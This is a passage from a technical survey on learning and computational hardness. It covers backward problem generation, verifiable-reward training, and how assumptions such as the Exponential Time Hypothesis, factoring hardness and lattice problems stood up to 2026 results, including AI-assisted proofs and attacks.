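This bias also gives gradient descent a signal about which bits are relevant. For a parity of 50 of the 100 bits, the label is 1 about 69% of the time when a relevant bit is 1, but only 32% of the time when an irrelevant bit is 1. With uniform inputs, both figures are 50%. A curriculum could start with inputs that are mostly zeros and gradually move towards uniform ones. The learner still has to find the parity itself, because a predictor that works only on inputs with few ones may fail as the inputs become more uniform.

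Pseudorandom functions stay hard to predict on fresh random inputs despite all these aids, even when the learner can make membership queries. Such queries let it label inputs from any distribution it can sample, in any order. It can also practise on functions whose keys it picks itself, so a curriculum built in these ways gives it nothing it couldn't have produced on its own. A teacher who knows the key can help more, for example by choosing inputs whose first bits encode the key.

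### Making problems from their answers

A learner can make its own training pairs by picking answers and computing the problems they solve. This fails for one-way functions because generating pairs and training on them is an efficient attack, and one-way functions resist all efficient attacks by definition. It can work when the problems contain patterns that the learner can use to find the answers.

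Lample and Charton (2019) used this method for calculus in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*. Differentiating a formula is mechanical, but integrating one can be difficult. If we pick the answer x sin x and differentiate it, we get the problem "integrate sin x + x cos x". A learner can recognize the product rule in this sum.

The problems came from three methods. The backward method differentiates random formulas. The forward method gives random formulas to an existing algebra program and keeps those it can integrate. The third method combines known integrals using integration by parts. The table shows how often transformers solved new problems of each type. Each transformer proposed 50 answers per problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one was correct.

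| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A transformer trained only on backward problems solved nearly all of them but few forward ones. Differentiation usually makes formulas longer, so the backward problems averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21. Forward problems averaged 19 symbols and their answers 50. The transformer had learned that integration shortens formulas, and it failed on simple problems such as x⁵ sin x, whose integral is long.

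Lample and Charton also report that their model solved 99.6% of 500 backward problems, while the commercial program Mathematica solved 84% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. But these problems came from the same generator as the model's training data. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) criticizes the generators for making training and test formulas far too similar.

*Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) applies the backward method to the open mathematical problem of finding Lyapunov functions, for which no general method is known. A Lyapunov function proves that a system is stable. It is positive everywhere except at the resting point, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves. For example, if x and y each shrink at a rate equal to their own value, x² + y² is a Lyapunov function because it changes at the rate −2(x²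 + y²).

To make a problem, they pick a random Lyapunov function V and construct a system for it. The simplest system always moves straight down the slope of V, but recovering V from it would only require integration. They therefore rescale the parts of the downhill motion at random and add sideways motion that doesn't change V, which makes the systems much more varied.

A transformer trained on a million such systems solved nearly all new ones from the same generator. It solved 73% of systems for which an existing algorithm had found Lyapunov functions, and 35% of the problems in a related test that required barrier functions, which may also be zero away from the resting point. Adding 300 barrier problems to the training data raised these figures to 83% and 89%.

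For random polynomial systems with two to five equations, the improved transformer found a Lyapunov function in 10.1% of cases. The best earlier neural method found one in 2.1%, and a standard algebraic method in 0.7%. Many random systems are unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so nobody knows how close 10.1% is to the highest possible rate.

The bias can be harder to remove in other problems. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat cite a 2020 paper by Yehuda and colleagues, who observed that backward generation for hard problems sometimes produces mainly easier instances. High accuracy on instances made from their answers is therefore weak evidence of high accuracy on instances that arise in other ways.

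### Rewarding correct answers

A program can also check a proposed integral or Lyapunov function, so a model can learn from its own attempts without anyone supplying a solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and says its main difficulty is that attempts rarely succeed.

In a common version, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each correct one earns a reward of 1. Training makes attempts more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if they scored below it. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing. The table shows how often a group of five attempts contains a success:

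| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a success in five attempts | Average number of groups until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 20 |
| One in a million | 0.0005% | 200,000 |
| 2^−128 (guessing a 128-bit key) | 1.5 × 10^−38 | 7 × 10^37 |

Partial credit can make a hard search easy. If a checker reports how many bits of a guessed 128-bit key are right, a learner can flip one bit at a time and find the whole key in 129 guesses. But the checker needs the key to compute this score. For a one-way function f, anyone can check a guess x′ by comparing f(x′) with the target, and can also count how many output bits match. No score that is easy to compute from public information helps enough, because an efficient learner that used it to invert f would be an efficient attack, and one-way functions have none by definition.

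Rewards work well when the model sometimes succeeds for the right reason. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples showed every step, and the rest showed only the answer. The transformers learned to write out the steps a quarter of the time and to guess otherwise. They guessed whenever they were set to always choose the most likely next symbol, so their accuracy in that setting stayed around 50% even after about 10 million examples. Rewarding correct answers then quickly raised it to 100%.

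The transformer can already compute the parity step by step, and the reward only makes it write out the steps more often. Worked solutions are always right and guesses are right half the time, so keeping only correct attempts doubles the ratio of worked solutions to guesses. One round raises the share of worked solutions from 25% to 40%. Once the share exceeds one third, the most likely response includes the steps. Starting from 1%, passing one third takes six rounds.

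Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simpler model, with a reward that checks every step. Training takes polynomial time if the share of worked examples is at least one over some polynomial in the number of bits. If the share were 2^−100, about 99 doublings would be enough in principle, but training would almost never include a worked example. They found a similar limit when training transformers to multiply seven-digit numbers. With steps in only 10% of the examples, the model didn't learn to use them in any of three runs, and rewards didn't help.

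Easier problems can provide the first successes. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to find paths in star-shaped graphs. Ten branches of ten nodes each led out from the centre, and the model had to list the path to a given endpoint. A program can do this easily by following the path back from the endpoint, but the model never succeeded with any of four training methods. Two of these methods reward useful intermediate steps, but they score a step by whether attempts that continue from it succeed more often, and no attempts succeeded.

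The model learned the task when half the training graphs had five branches of five nodes. Graphs with two branches of five nodes or five branches of two nodes didn't help, because the model learned shortcuts that worked only on those graphs. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so a teacher doesn't have to know in advance which problems are useful.

Having too few successful attempts also limits training on practical tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 real software bugs. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and it gained no new ability to fix bugs. *T1* (2026) trains agents to carry out long tasks on the command line. Because too few attempts succeeded completely to provide a useful signal, it rewarded the number of separate checks each attempt passed, so that the agent could learn from partly correct work.

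Someone has to write these checks, and the checks may not capture the whole task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses a proof checker to reward programs that provably meet a written specification. The checker doesn't test whether the specification describes what the user wanted. Removing many of the specifications that were too easy to satisfy made the reward match the intended tasks more closely, but it made successes rarer.

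## How functions and assumptions believed hard have held up

Most hardness results rest on unproved assumptions, and the main evidence for these assumptions is that many people have tried to refute them and failed. That evidence is weaker the more often such assumptions turn out to be false, and several did in 2026.

### Functions that people have tried to invert

Factoring records have risen slowly. RSA Laboratories began publishing products of two large primes as public challenges in 1991. Researchers factored a 512-bit challenge in 1999, a 768-bit one in 2009 and an 829-bit one in 2020. In 2026 the record rose to 862 bits and, sixteen days later, to 896 bits, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The earlier records used the number field sieve. By its running-time formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes only about seven times as much work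 as factoring an 829-bit one, so the new record didn't require a new method. By the same formula, factoring the 2,048-bit numbers in common use would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one.

Other functions have failed suddenly. SIKE, a public-key system based on maps between elliptic curves, was a candidate for a US standard until July 2022. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru then published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. The attack uses extra points on the curves that SIKE reveals so that two people can agree on a key. No efficient way is known to find a map between two given curves without those points.

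Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours to find the attack, which effectively halves the strength of the key. Halving a 128-bit strength would reduce an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Claude also attacked a seven-round version of AES, the most widely used block cipher, which has at least ten rounds in its full form.

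A function that is hard to invert on random inputs offers no protection if its inputs come from a guessable source. Widely used US standards for elliptic curves depend on 160-bit seeds that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that a Claude model had traced the seeds in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. There are 2^160 possible seeds, but a clock that counts seconds takes only about 32 million values in a year. Trying them all would work against any generator, even one that is hard to invert on random inputs.

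### Exact exponents

Some of the assumptions that fell in October 2026 concern problems that are easy in the theoretical sense. The 3SUM problem asks whether three of n integers add to zero. A simple algorithm takes about n² steps, and theorists had assumed that no algorithm takes n^c steps for any c below 2. That assumption implied lower bounds for many other problems, as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes. Theorists had also hypothesized that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps.

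On October 5, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The savings are tiny; for 3SUM on a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n². In November, Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir refuted a similar hypothesis about finding cliques of a fixed size.

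None of the hardness results for learning and inference relied on these hypotheses, but the hypotheses do show that assuming an exact exponent is risky, even when no one has found a better algorithm for decades.

### A faster algorithm for 3SAT

Theorists believe that 3SAT takes more than polynomial time to solve. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time on formulas with n variables. Researchers have lowered the time from 2^n to about 1.307^n, but the exponent still grows in proportion to n. Under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), the time required approaches 2^n as the clauses get longer.

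On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that takes time

2^O(n log log n/√log n)

multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and clauses. It works for clauses of any fixed length. Anthropic released an algorithm with the same bound. Since log log n/√log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0. Both the ETH and SETH are therefore false.

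Majdoddin (2026) explains Anthropic's method in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. Roughly, it divides the clauses among K nodes and joins every pair with an edge. Each edge carries bits that its two nodes must agree on, such as the values of shared variables. Each node has a table that records, for every combination of bits on its edges, whether its clauses hold. For each way of setting the bits on all the edges, we multiply the K matching table entries. The sum of these products is the number of satisfying assignments.

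With three nodes, the tables are matrices A, B and C, and the sum is the trace of ABC. If each edge carries λ bits, trying every combination takes 2^(3λ) steps, while fast matrix multiplication takes about 2^(2.37λ).

For more nodes, the algorithm replaces the test that neighbouring nodes agree with a sum of positive and negative terms. Each term is quick to evaluate if we process the nodes in the right order, which can differ from term to term. The algorithm then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process. Each additional level squares the number of nodes, K, and multiplies the exponent, measured per bit, by about 1/√2. After t levels, K is 2^(2^t), so log₂ K is 2^t, and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 2^(t/2), which is √log₂ K. This gives the √log n in the running time. The factor log log n comes from a preliminary step that splits a general formula into many formulas with fewer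 clauses.

OpenAI also published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a Chinese news report, 许 (2026) writes that Ryan Williams of MIT led an outside review and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one. Simpler proofs soon followed. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) describes an 18-page, self-contained proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted in November. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own.

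The ETH stood for 27 years before an elementary 18-page proof refuted it. Because a short refutation can escape many experts for decades, failed attempts to refute other assumptions are also weaker evidence that those assumptions are true.

### Where the new algorithm starts to win

The new algorithm is useless in practice. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O, the exponent is n times (log₂ log₂ n)/√(log₂ n). The factor multiplying n is about 1.05 for a thousand variables and 0.97 for a million. It reaches 0.5 at 2^256 variables, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

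The actual constants are far worse. Majdoddin calculated the sizes at which the proved bounds first beat the best earlier algorithms:

| Algorithm | Formulas | First wins at about |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | As many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | As many clauses as variables | 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published | Any 3SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |
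| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | Any 3SAT formula | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

OpenAI's main algorithm simply tries every setting when there are fewer than about 2^(1.09 × 10^10) variables.

Better constants would not make this approach practical. Majdoddin analysed a class of algorithms that contains Anthropic's recursion, and estimated that none of them offers a gain on general 3SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. Getting past this limit would require a new way of grouping the nodes.

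### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

The refutation left hundreds of published lower bounds without their assumption. Brunner and colleagues propose basing them on an older assumption. In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt suggested measuring a problem by its power index, the infimum of the powers α for which some algorithm solves it in time 2^(L^α) on inputs of length L. Their Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) holds that satisfiability has power index 1, meaning that for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves it in time 2^(L^(1−ε)).

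The new algorithms are far from refuting SH. They divide the exponent by slightly less than √log n, while SH rules out only algorithms that divide it by a fixed power of n, such as n^0.01, which is much larger than √log n for large enough n. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) also notes that the new algorithms do not save a fixed power of the formula's size.

Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to a statement about 3SAT in which the number of variables n replaces the length L. They also give a general rule for repairing old proofs. Suppose a reduction turns every 3SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into an instance of another problem with size about (n + m)^b. If SH holds, no algorithm solves the other problem in time 2^(N^(1/b−ε)), where N is the instance size and ε is any positive constant. For example, the ETH implied that colouring a graph of N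 vertices with three colours takes time 2^Ω(N). SH implies a slightly weaker lower bound of 2^(N^(1−ε)).

SH cannot replace the ETH where logarithmic factors matter. One example is the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes are arranged in a k × k grid has a clique with one node from each row. Trying every choice takes about k^k steps, or 2^(k log k). The ETH implied that no algorithm does much better. SH rules out only algorithms that take 2^(k^(1−ε)) steps, so it allows one that takes 2^O(k). Stefan Szeider has proposed treating the old bound for this problem as a new hypothesis.

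Researchers have never scrutinized SH the way they did the ETH, and Brunner and colleagues also allow for the possibility that SH is false. If someone solved satisfiability in time 2^(√L), theorists could still assume that the problem's power index is above zero.

### Why most functions are no easier to invert

Inverting a function means searching for an input that gives a known output, and any such search can be written as a 3SAT problem. Whether a faster 3SAT algorithm threatens a given one-way function depends on how many gates it takes to compute the function.

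Suppose that a circuit with s gates computes f on n input bits. To find an input that gives a target output, we introduce a variable for each gate. An AND gate with inputs x and y and output z becomes three clauses:

(not z or x) and (not z or y) and (z or not x or not y)

These clauses are all true exactly when z equals "x and y". Other gates work similarly. We then add clauses that fix the output gates to the target. Any satisfying setting contains an input that f maps to the target. The formula has about n + s variables and a few clauses per gate.

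Anthropic's algorithm solves 3SAT with m clauses in time 2^O(m/√log m), so it can invert a function f computed by a circuit of size s in time 2^O(s/√log s). Exhaustive search needs only 2^n evaluations of f, where n is the input length, so the new algorithm can be faster only if s is smaller than a constant times n√log n. Since a circuit has to read its input, s is usually at least about n, and the algorithm helps only when s is nearly linear in n.

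The functions that people use for encryption are far above this limit. The table counts gates in simple, direct circuits:

| Function to invert | Unknown bits | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AES with a 128-bit key | 128 | About 30,000 |
| Multiplication of two 1,024-bit primes | 2,048 | About 6 million |
| Learning with errors (LWE), 1,024 unknowns modulo 2^20 | 20,480 | Hundreds of millions |

Even ignoring the hidden constant, the new algorithm would take about 2^7,800 steps to find an AES key, since 30,000/√log₂ 30,000 is about 7,800. Exhaustive search takes 2^128. For LWE, checking a guessed secret against as many equations as it has unknowns takes n² multiplications, while the secret has only about 2n log₂ n bits when q is n². The formula grows much faster than the secret, so the algorithm has no advantage over exhaustive search at larger sizes either.

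Computational Complexity points out that the algorithm also gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3SAT adds too many variables. Solving every NP problem in subexponential time would require solving 3SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), far below the new bound.

Local functions, in which each output bit depends on a constant number d of input bits, are an exception. They need no variables for gates. Take the earlier predicate, which combines the parity of two bits with the majority of three others, and suppose that an output reading positions 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3 equals 0. The pattern 10000 would make it 1, so we exclude that pattern with the clause

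(not x₄ or x₂ or x₁ or x₅ or x₃)

Sixteen of the 32 input patterns give 1, so sixteen clauses fully describe this output. However many outputs there are, the resulting formula has five literals per clause and uses only the original n variables. The new algorithm then finds the input in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n). More generally, no function of constant locality, where each output depends on a fixed number of input bits, can be exponentially hard to invert.

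Benny Applebaum, Yuval Ishai and Eyal Kushilevitz showed in 2004 how to turn any one-way function with a circuit of logarithmic depth into a one-way function in which each output bit depends on only four input bits. The conversion adds random input bits, and their number grows with the size of the original function's circuit. The local function therefore has many more unknowns, so the attack doesn't extend to the original function.

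### Lattices with structure

LWE supports many of the learning results, and a related assumption weakened in November 2026. In plain LWE, every coefficient in the equations is random. Practical systems use structured versions to save space. With four unknowns, for example, the coefficients 3, 1, 4, 2 in one equation might determine those in the next three:

−2, 3, 1, 4

−4, −2, 3, 1

−1, −4, −2, 3

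Each row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the sign changed on the number that wraps around. ML-KEM, the standard version of Kyber, arranges its coefficients in blocks of this kind with n = 256 rows. Its smallest version has 2 × 2 blocks, so 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144 coefficients. Cryptographers call the number of blocks per side the rank k, and the lattices behind such systems module lattices.

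Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 30, 2026) gives its running time as n^(poly(k) log n), ignoring polynomial factors. For any fixed rank k, this is n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. If the constant in the exponent were 1, the running time would rise from 2^64 at n = 256 to 2^100 at n = 1,024, while 2^n would rise from 2^256 to 2^1,024.

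The constant is enormous. According to CIRG, the attack on the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. NIST designed that version to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, and earlier attacks need much less computation than the new one. The more secure versions of ML-KEM increase the rank and keep n at 256, so the finding about large n doesn't apply to ML-KEM directly. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed at the sizes people use. It recommends that users continue the move to quantum-resistant encryption and choose the highest security level they can support.

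Anthropic's other findings matter more for learning theory, because Regev's encryption, which Klivans and Sherstov and later Vardi used to prove that learning is hard, relies on plain LWE, an unstructured lattice problem. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and some of its results strengthen the theoretical case for their security. CIRG considers the findings meaningful evidence that mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices can resist quantum attacks. When a search finds weaknesses in one version of a problem but not in another, its failure is stronger evidence that the second is hard than the usual absence of reported attacks, because we know that the searcher was capable.

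Structure has also made lattices vulnerable to the new 3SAT algorithm. CIRG mentions separate attacks that use the algorithm to solve structured problems on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time. These attacks may work because structured equations allow fast polynomial multiplication and so need fewer gates than plain ones.

### Which learning results still have their assumptions

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Xiaoyu Li posted a paper titled *What does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mean for learning theory?* According to Brunner and colleagues, Li proposes a range of replacements for the ETH, one for each constant c. Each assumes that no randomized algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(L/(log L)^c), where L is the total number of times variables occur in the formula. The assumption gets weaker as c increases. The new algorithms take time 2^O(L/√log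 L), which refutes the assumption for every c below 1/2 and leaves it open for larger values.

The refutation's effect on a theorem depends on how much hardness the theorem assumed. Most of the theorems about learning assumed only that some problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, and they still stand. They include the proof that polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn, Pitt and Valiant's theorem, and Klivans and Sherstov's result for intersections of halfspaces.

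The DNF results of Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz also assume only that polynomial-time algorithms fail, in their case on random K-SAT formulas. The new algorithm solves these formulas in subexponential time, which does not contradict that assumption. Part of the evidence for the assumption is an unconditional proof that the sum-of-squares method cannot refute random formulas with n^(K/2−ε) clauses, even with a subexponential number of constraints.

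Some theorems assume more than polynomial-time hardness without relying on the ETH. Vardi's result for juntas and decision trees assumes that no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^O(n^β), and β = 0.51 is enough. Vardi lists other results that assume subexponential hardness of LWE or of lattice problems, covering mixtures of Gaussian distributions, halfspaces with some wrong labels, intersections of a few halfspaces, and worked solutions from several sources. The gate count shows why the new 3SAT algorithm does not affect these assumptions. They are still riskier than assuming polynomial-time hardness, since a moderately better attack on LWE could refute them without breaking any encryption.

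Theorems that assumed the ETH itself need a new assumption. For the class of rules that Blanc and colleagues constructed, SH gives a slightly weaker trade-off between examples and time. They had also proved a version of their result from a more general assumption, that some problem whose solutions take p(n) steps to check needs time 2^Ω(p(n)) to solve. That assumption is also false, at least on the standard multitape Turing machine. Computational Complexity reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that the new algorithm speeds up every such search to time 2^O(T(log log T)³/√log T), where T is the number of steps needed to check a solution.

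### Learning formulas without negations

In *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) studied monotone formulas, which use AND and OR but no negations. Assuming that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds for randomized algorithms, they proved that learning monotone formulas of size N on N inputs takes time N^Ω(log N). This holds even if the learner may output a far larger monotone circuit, of size N^((log N)^(1−α)) for any constant α > 0.

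The learner has more freedom than in Pitt and Valiant's theorem but less than a fully improper learner, since it can't use negations. Cavalar and colleagues explain that no one can yet remove this restriction, because proving that improper learning of monotone formulas is hard would be at least as difficult as proving that learning general circuits is NP-hard.

Their proof starts from a 3SAT formula F with v variables and works in three steps:

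1. Write a second formula, which states that F has a refutation of a certain shape. A refutation here is a derivation of a contradiction in a simple proof system called Resolution. If F is satisfiable, it has no refutation, and about √v questions are enough to expose any supposed one as false. If F is unsatisfiable, disproving the second formula requires extremely long clauses.
2. Convert the second formula into labelled examples, using a technique called lifting, which relates the difficulty of refuting a formula to the size of monotone circuits. If F is satisfiable, a small monotone formula fits the examples. If not, even much larger monotone circuits do little better than guessing.
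3. Run the learner and test its output on new examples. Good predictions mean that F is satisfiable.

The examples have N inputs, where N is about 2^√v, so N^(log N) is about 2^v, the number of possible settings of F. For v = 10,000, ignoring constants, N is 2^100 and N^(log N) is 2^10,000. A learner that takes time N^o(log N) would therefore solve 3SAT in time 2^o(v). This was impossible under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but it is now known to be possible.

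If SH holds for randomized algorithms, it should restore nearly the same bound, so that learning monotone formulas still takes more than N^((log N)^(1−ε)) time for every constant ε > 0. A learner that ran within that time would take at most 2^((log N)^(2−ε)) steps, which is about 2^(v^(1−ε/2)). This would lower the power of v in the exponent for 3SAT by a constant and refute SH. Building the examples takes about 2^√v steps, and the framework of Brunner and colleagues allows reductions this slow.

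Cavalar and colleagues proved a similar bound for estimating the size of the smallest monotone circuit that fits a list of examples. Under their assumption, even estimating this size to within a factor of M^(1−ε) takes time M^Ω(log M), where M is the length of the list in bits.

Smaller lower bounds are harder to restore under SH. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) cites a result by Caleb Koch, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who also assumed the randomized ETH. They showed that learners that output DNFs cannot learn DNFs or decision trees of size s on n inputs in time about n^(log log s). Proving this bound from SH would require showing that a learner that fast yields a 3SAT algorithm whose running time has an exponent smaller by a fixed power. A reduction that worked under the ETH may shrink the exponent by much less.

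When a paper's results rest on different assumptions, refuting some of them may affect only part of the paper. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) uses three assumptions. Two of them, the ETH and the stronger Gap-ETH, are now known to be false. The third and weakest is W[1] ≠ FPT, which means that no algorithm finds a clique of k nodes in time Φ(k) multiplied by a fixed polynomial in the size of the graph, for any computable function Φ. The ETH implies W[1] ≠ FPT, but W[1] ≠ FPT could be true even though the ETH is false, so it remains open.

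Gap-ETH was the assumption that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable 3SAT formulas from those in which every assignment makes at least a fixed fraction of the clauses false. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) bases its lower bound on Gap-ETH, and Goel and colleagues used the same assumption in their lower bound for the accuracy of trained ReLU networks. It had to be assumed separately because the best reduction from ordinary 3SAT to this version lengthens the formula by a factor that is a power of the logarithm of its length, so the reduction can't give a bound of the form 2^Ω(n). SH ignores logarithmic factors, so it implies a slightly weaker form of Gap-ETH. Each lower bound must still be checked separately, because later steps in its proof may lose larger factors than SH allows.

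| What is hard | Assumption | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proper learning of short DNFs | RP ≠ NP | Open, widely believed |
| Learning polynomial-size circuits | One-way functions exist | Open, widely believed |
| Learning intersections of many halfspaces | LWE takes more than polynomial time | Open; no known weakness without structure |
| Improper learning of DNFs | Random K-SAT or local generators resist polynomial-time attacks | Open |
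| Learning small juntas and decision trees | LWE takes more than 2^O(n^β) time | Open, but stronger than the assumptions above |
| Learning from the fewest possible examples | Randomized ETH | False; SH gives a slightly weaker bound |
| Learning monotone formulas with monotone circuits | Randomized ETH | False; SH should give a slightly weaker bound |
| Learning DNFs and decision trees in time n^(log log s) | Randomized ETH | False; no immediate replacement |
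| Robust proper learning of halfspaces | Gap-ETH | False; SH implies a weaker form |

### P versus NP

All the open assumptions in the table would be false if P = NP. The events of 2026 have not settled whether P = NP, and the refutation of the ETH is little evidence either way, because satisfiability could have an algorithm that takes 2^O(n/√log n) steps without having one that takes polynomial time.

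The obvious way to prove that P ≠ NP is to show that some function in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size. Theorists remain very far from showing this. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, nobody has yet proved that any function in NP needs circuits of more than linear size.

Most experts have long believed that P ≠ NP, and the majority has grown. In William Gasarch's polls, 61% of respondents expected P ≠ NP in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. These polls reflect only the beliefs of people who chose to answer, and all of them came before the refutations of 2026. Many theorists had also believed the ETH.

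Recent AI results have changed some minds about how soon P versus NP might be settled, but not about which answer to expect. On November 24, 2026, Lance Fortnow wrote about the proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The next day, Scott Aaronson wrote on the blog Shtetl-Optimized that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far", which Aaronson had never felt before. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. In a December post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".
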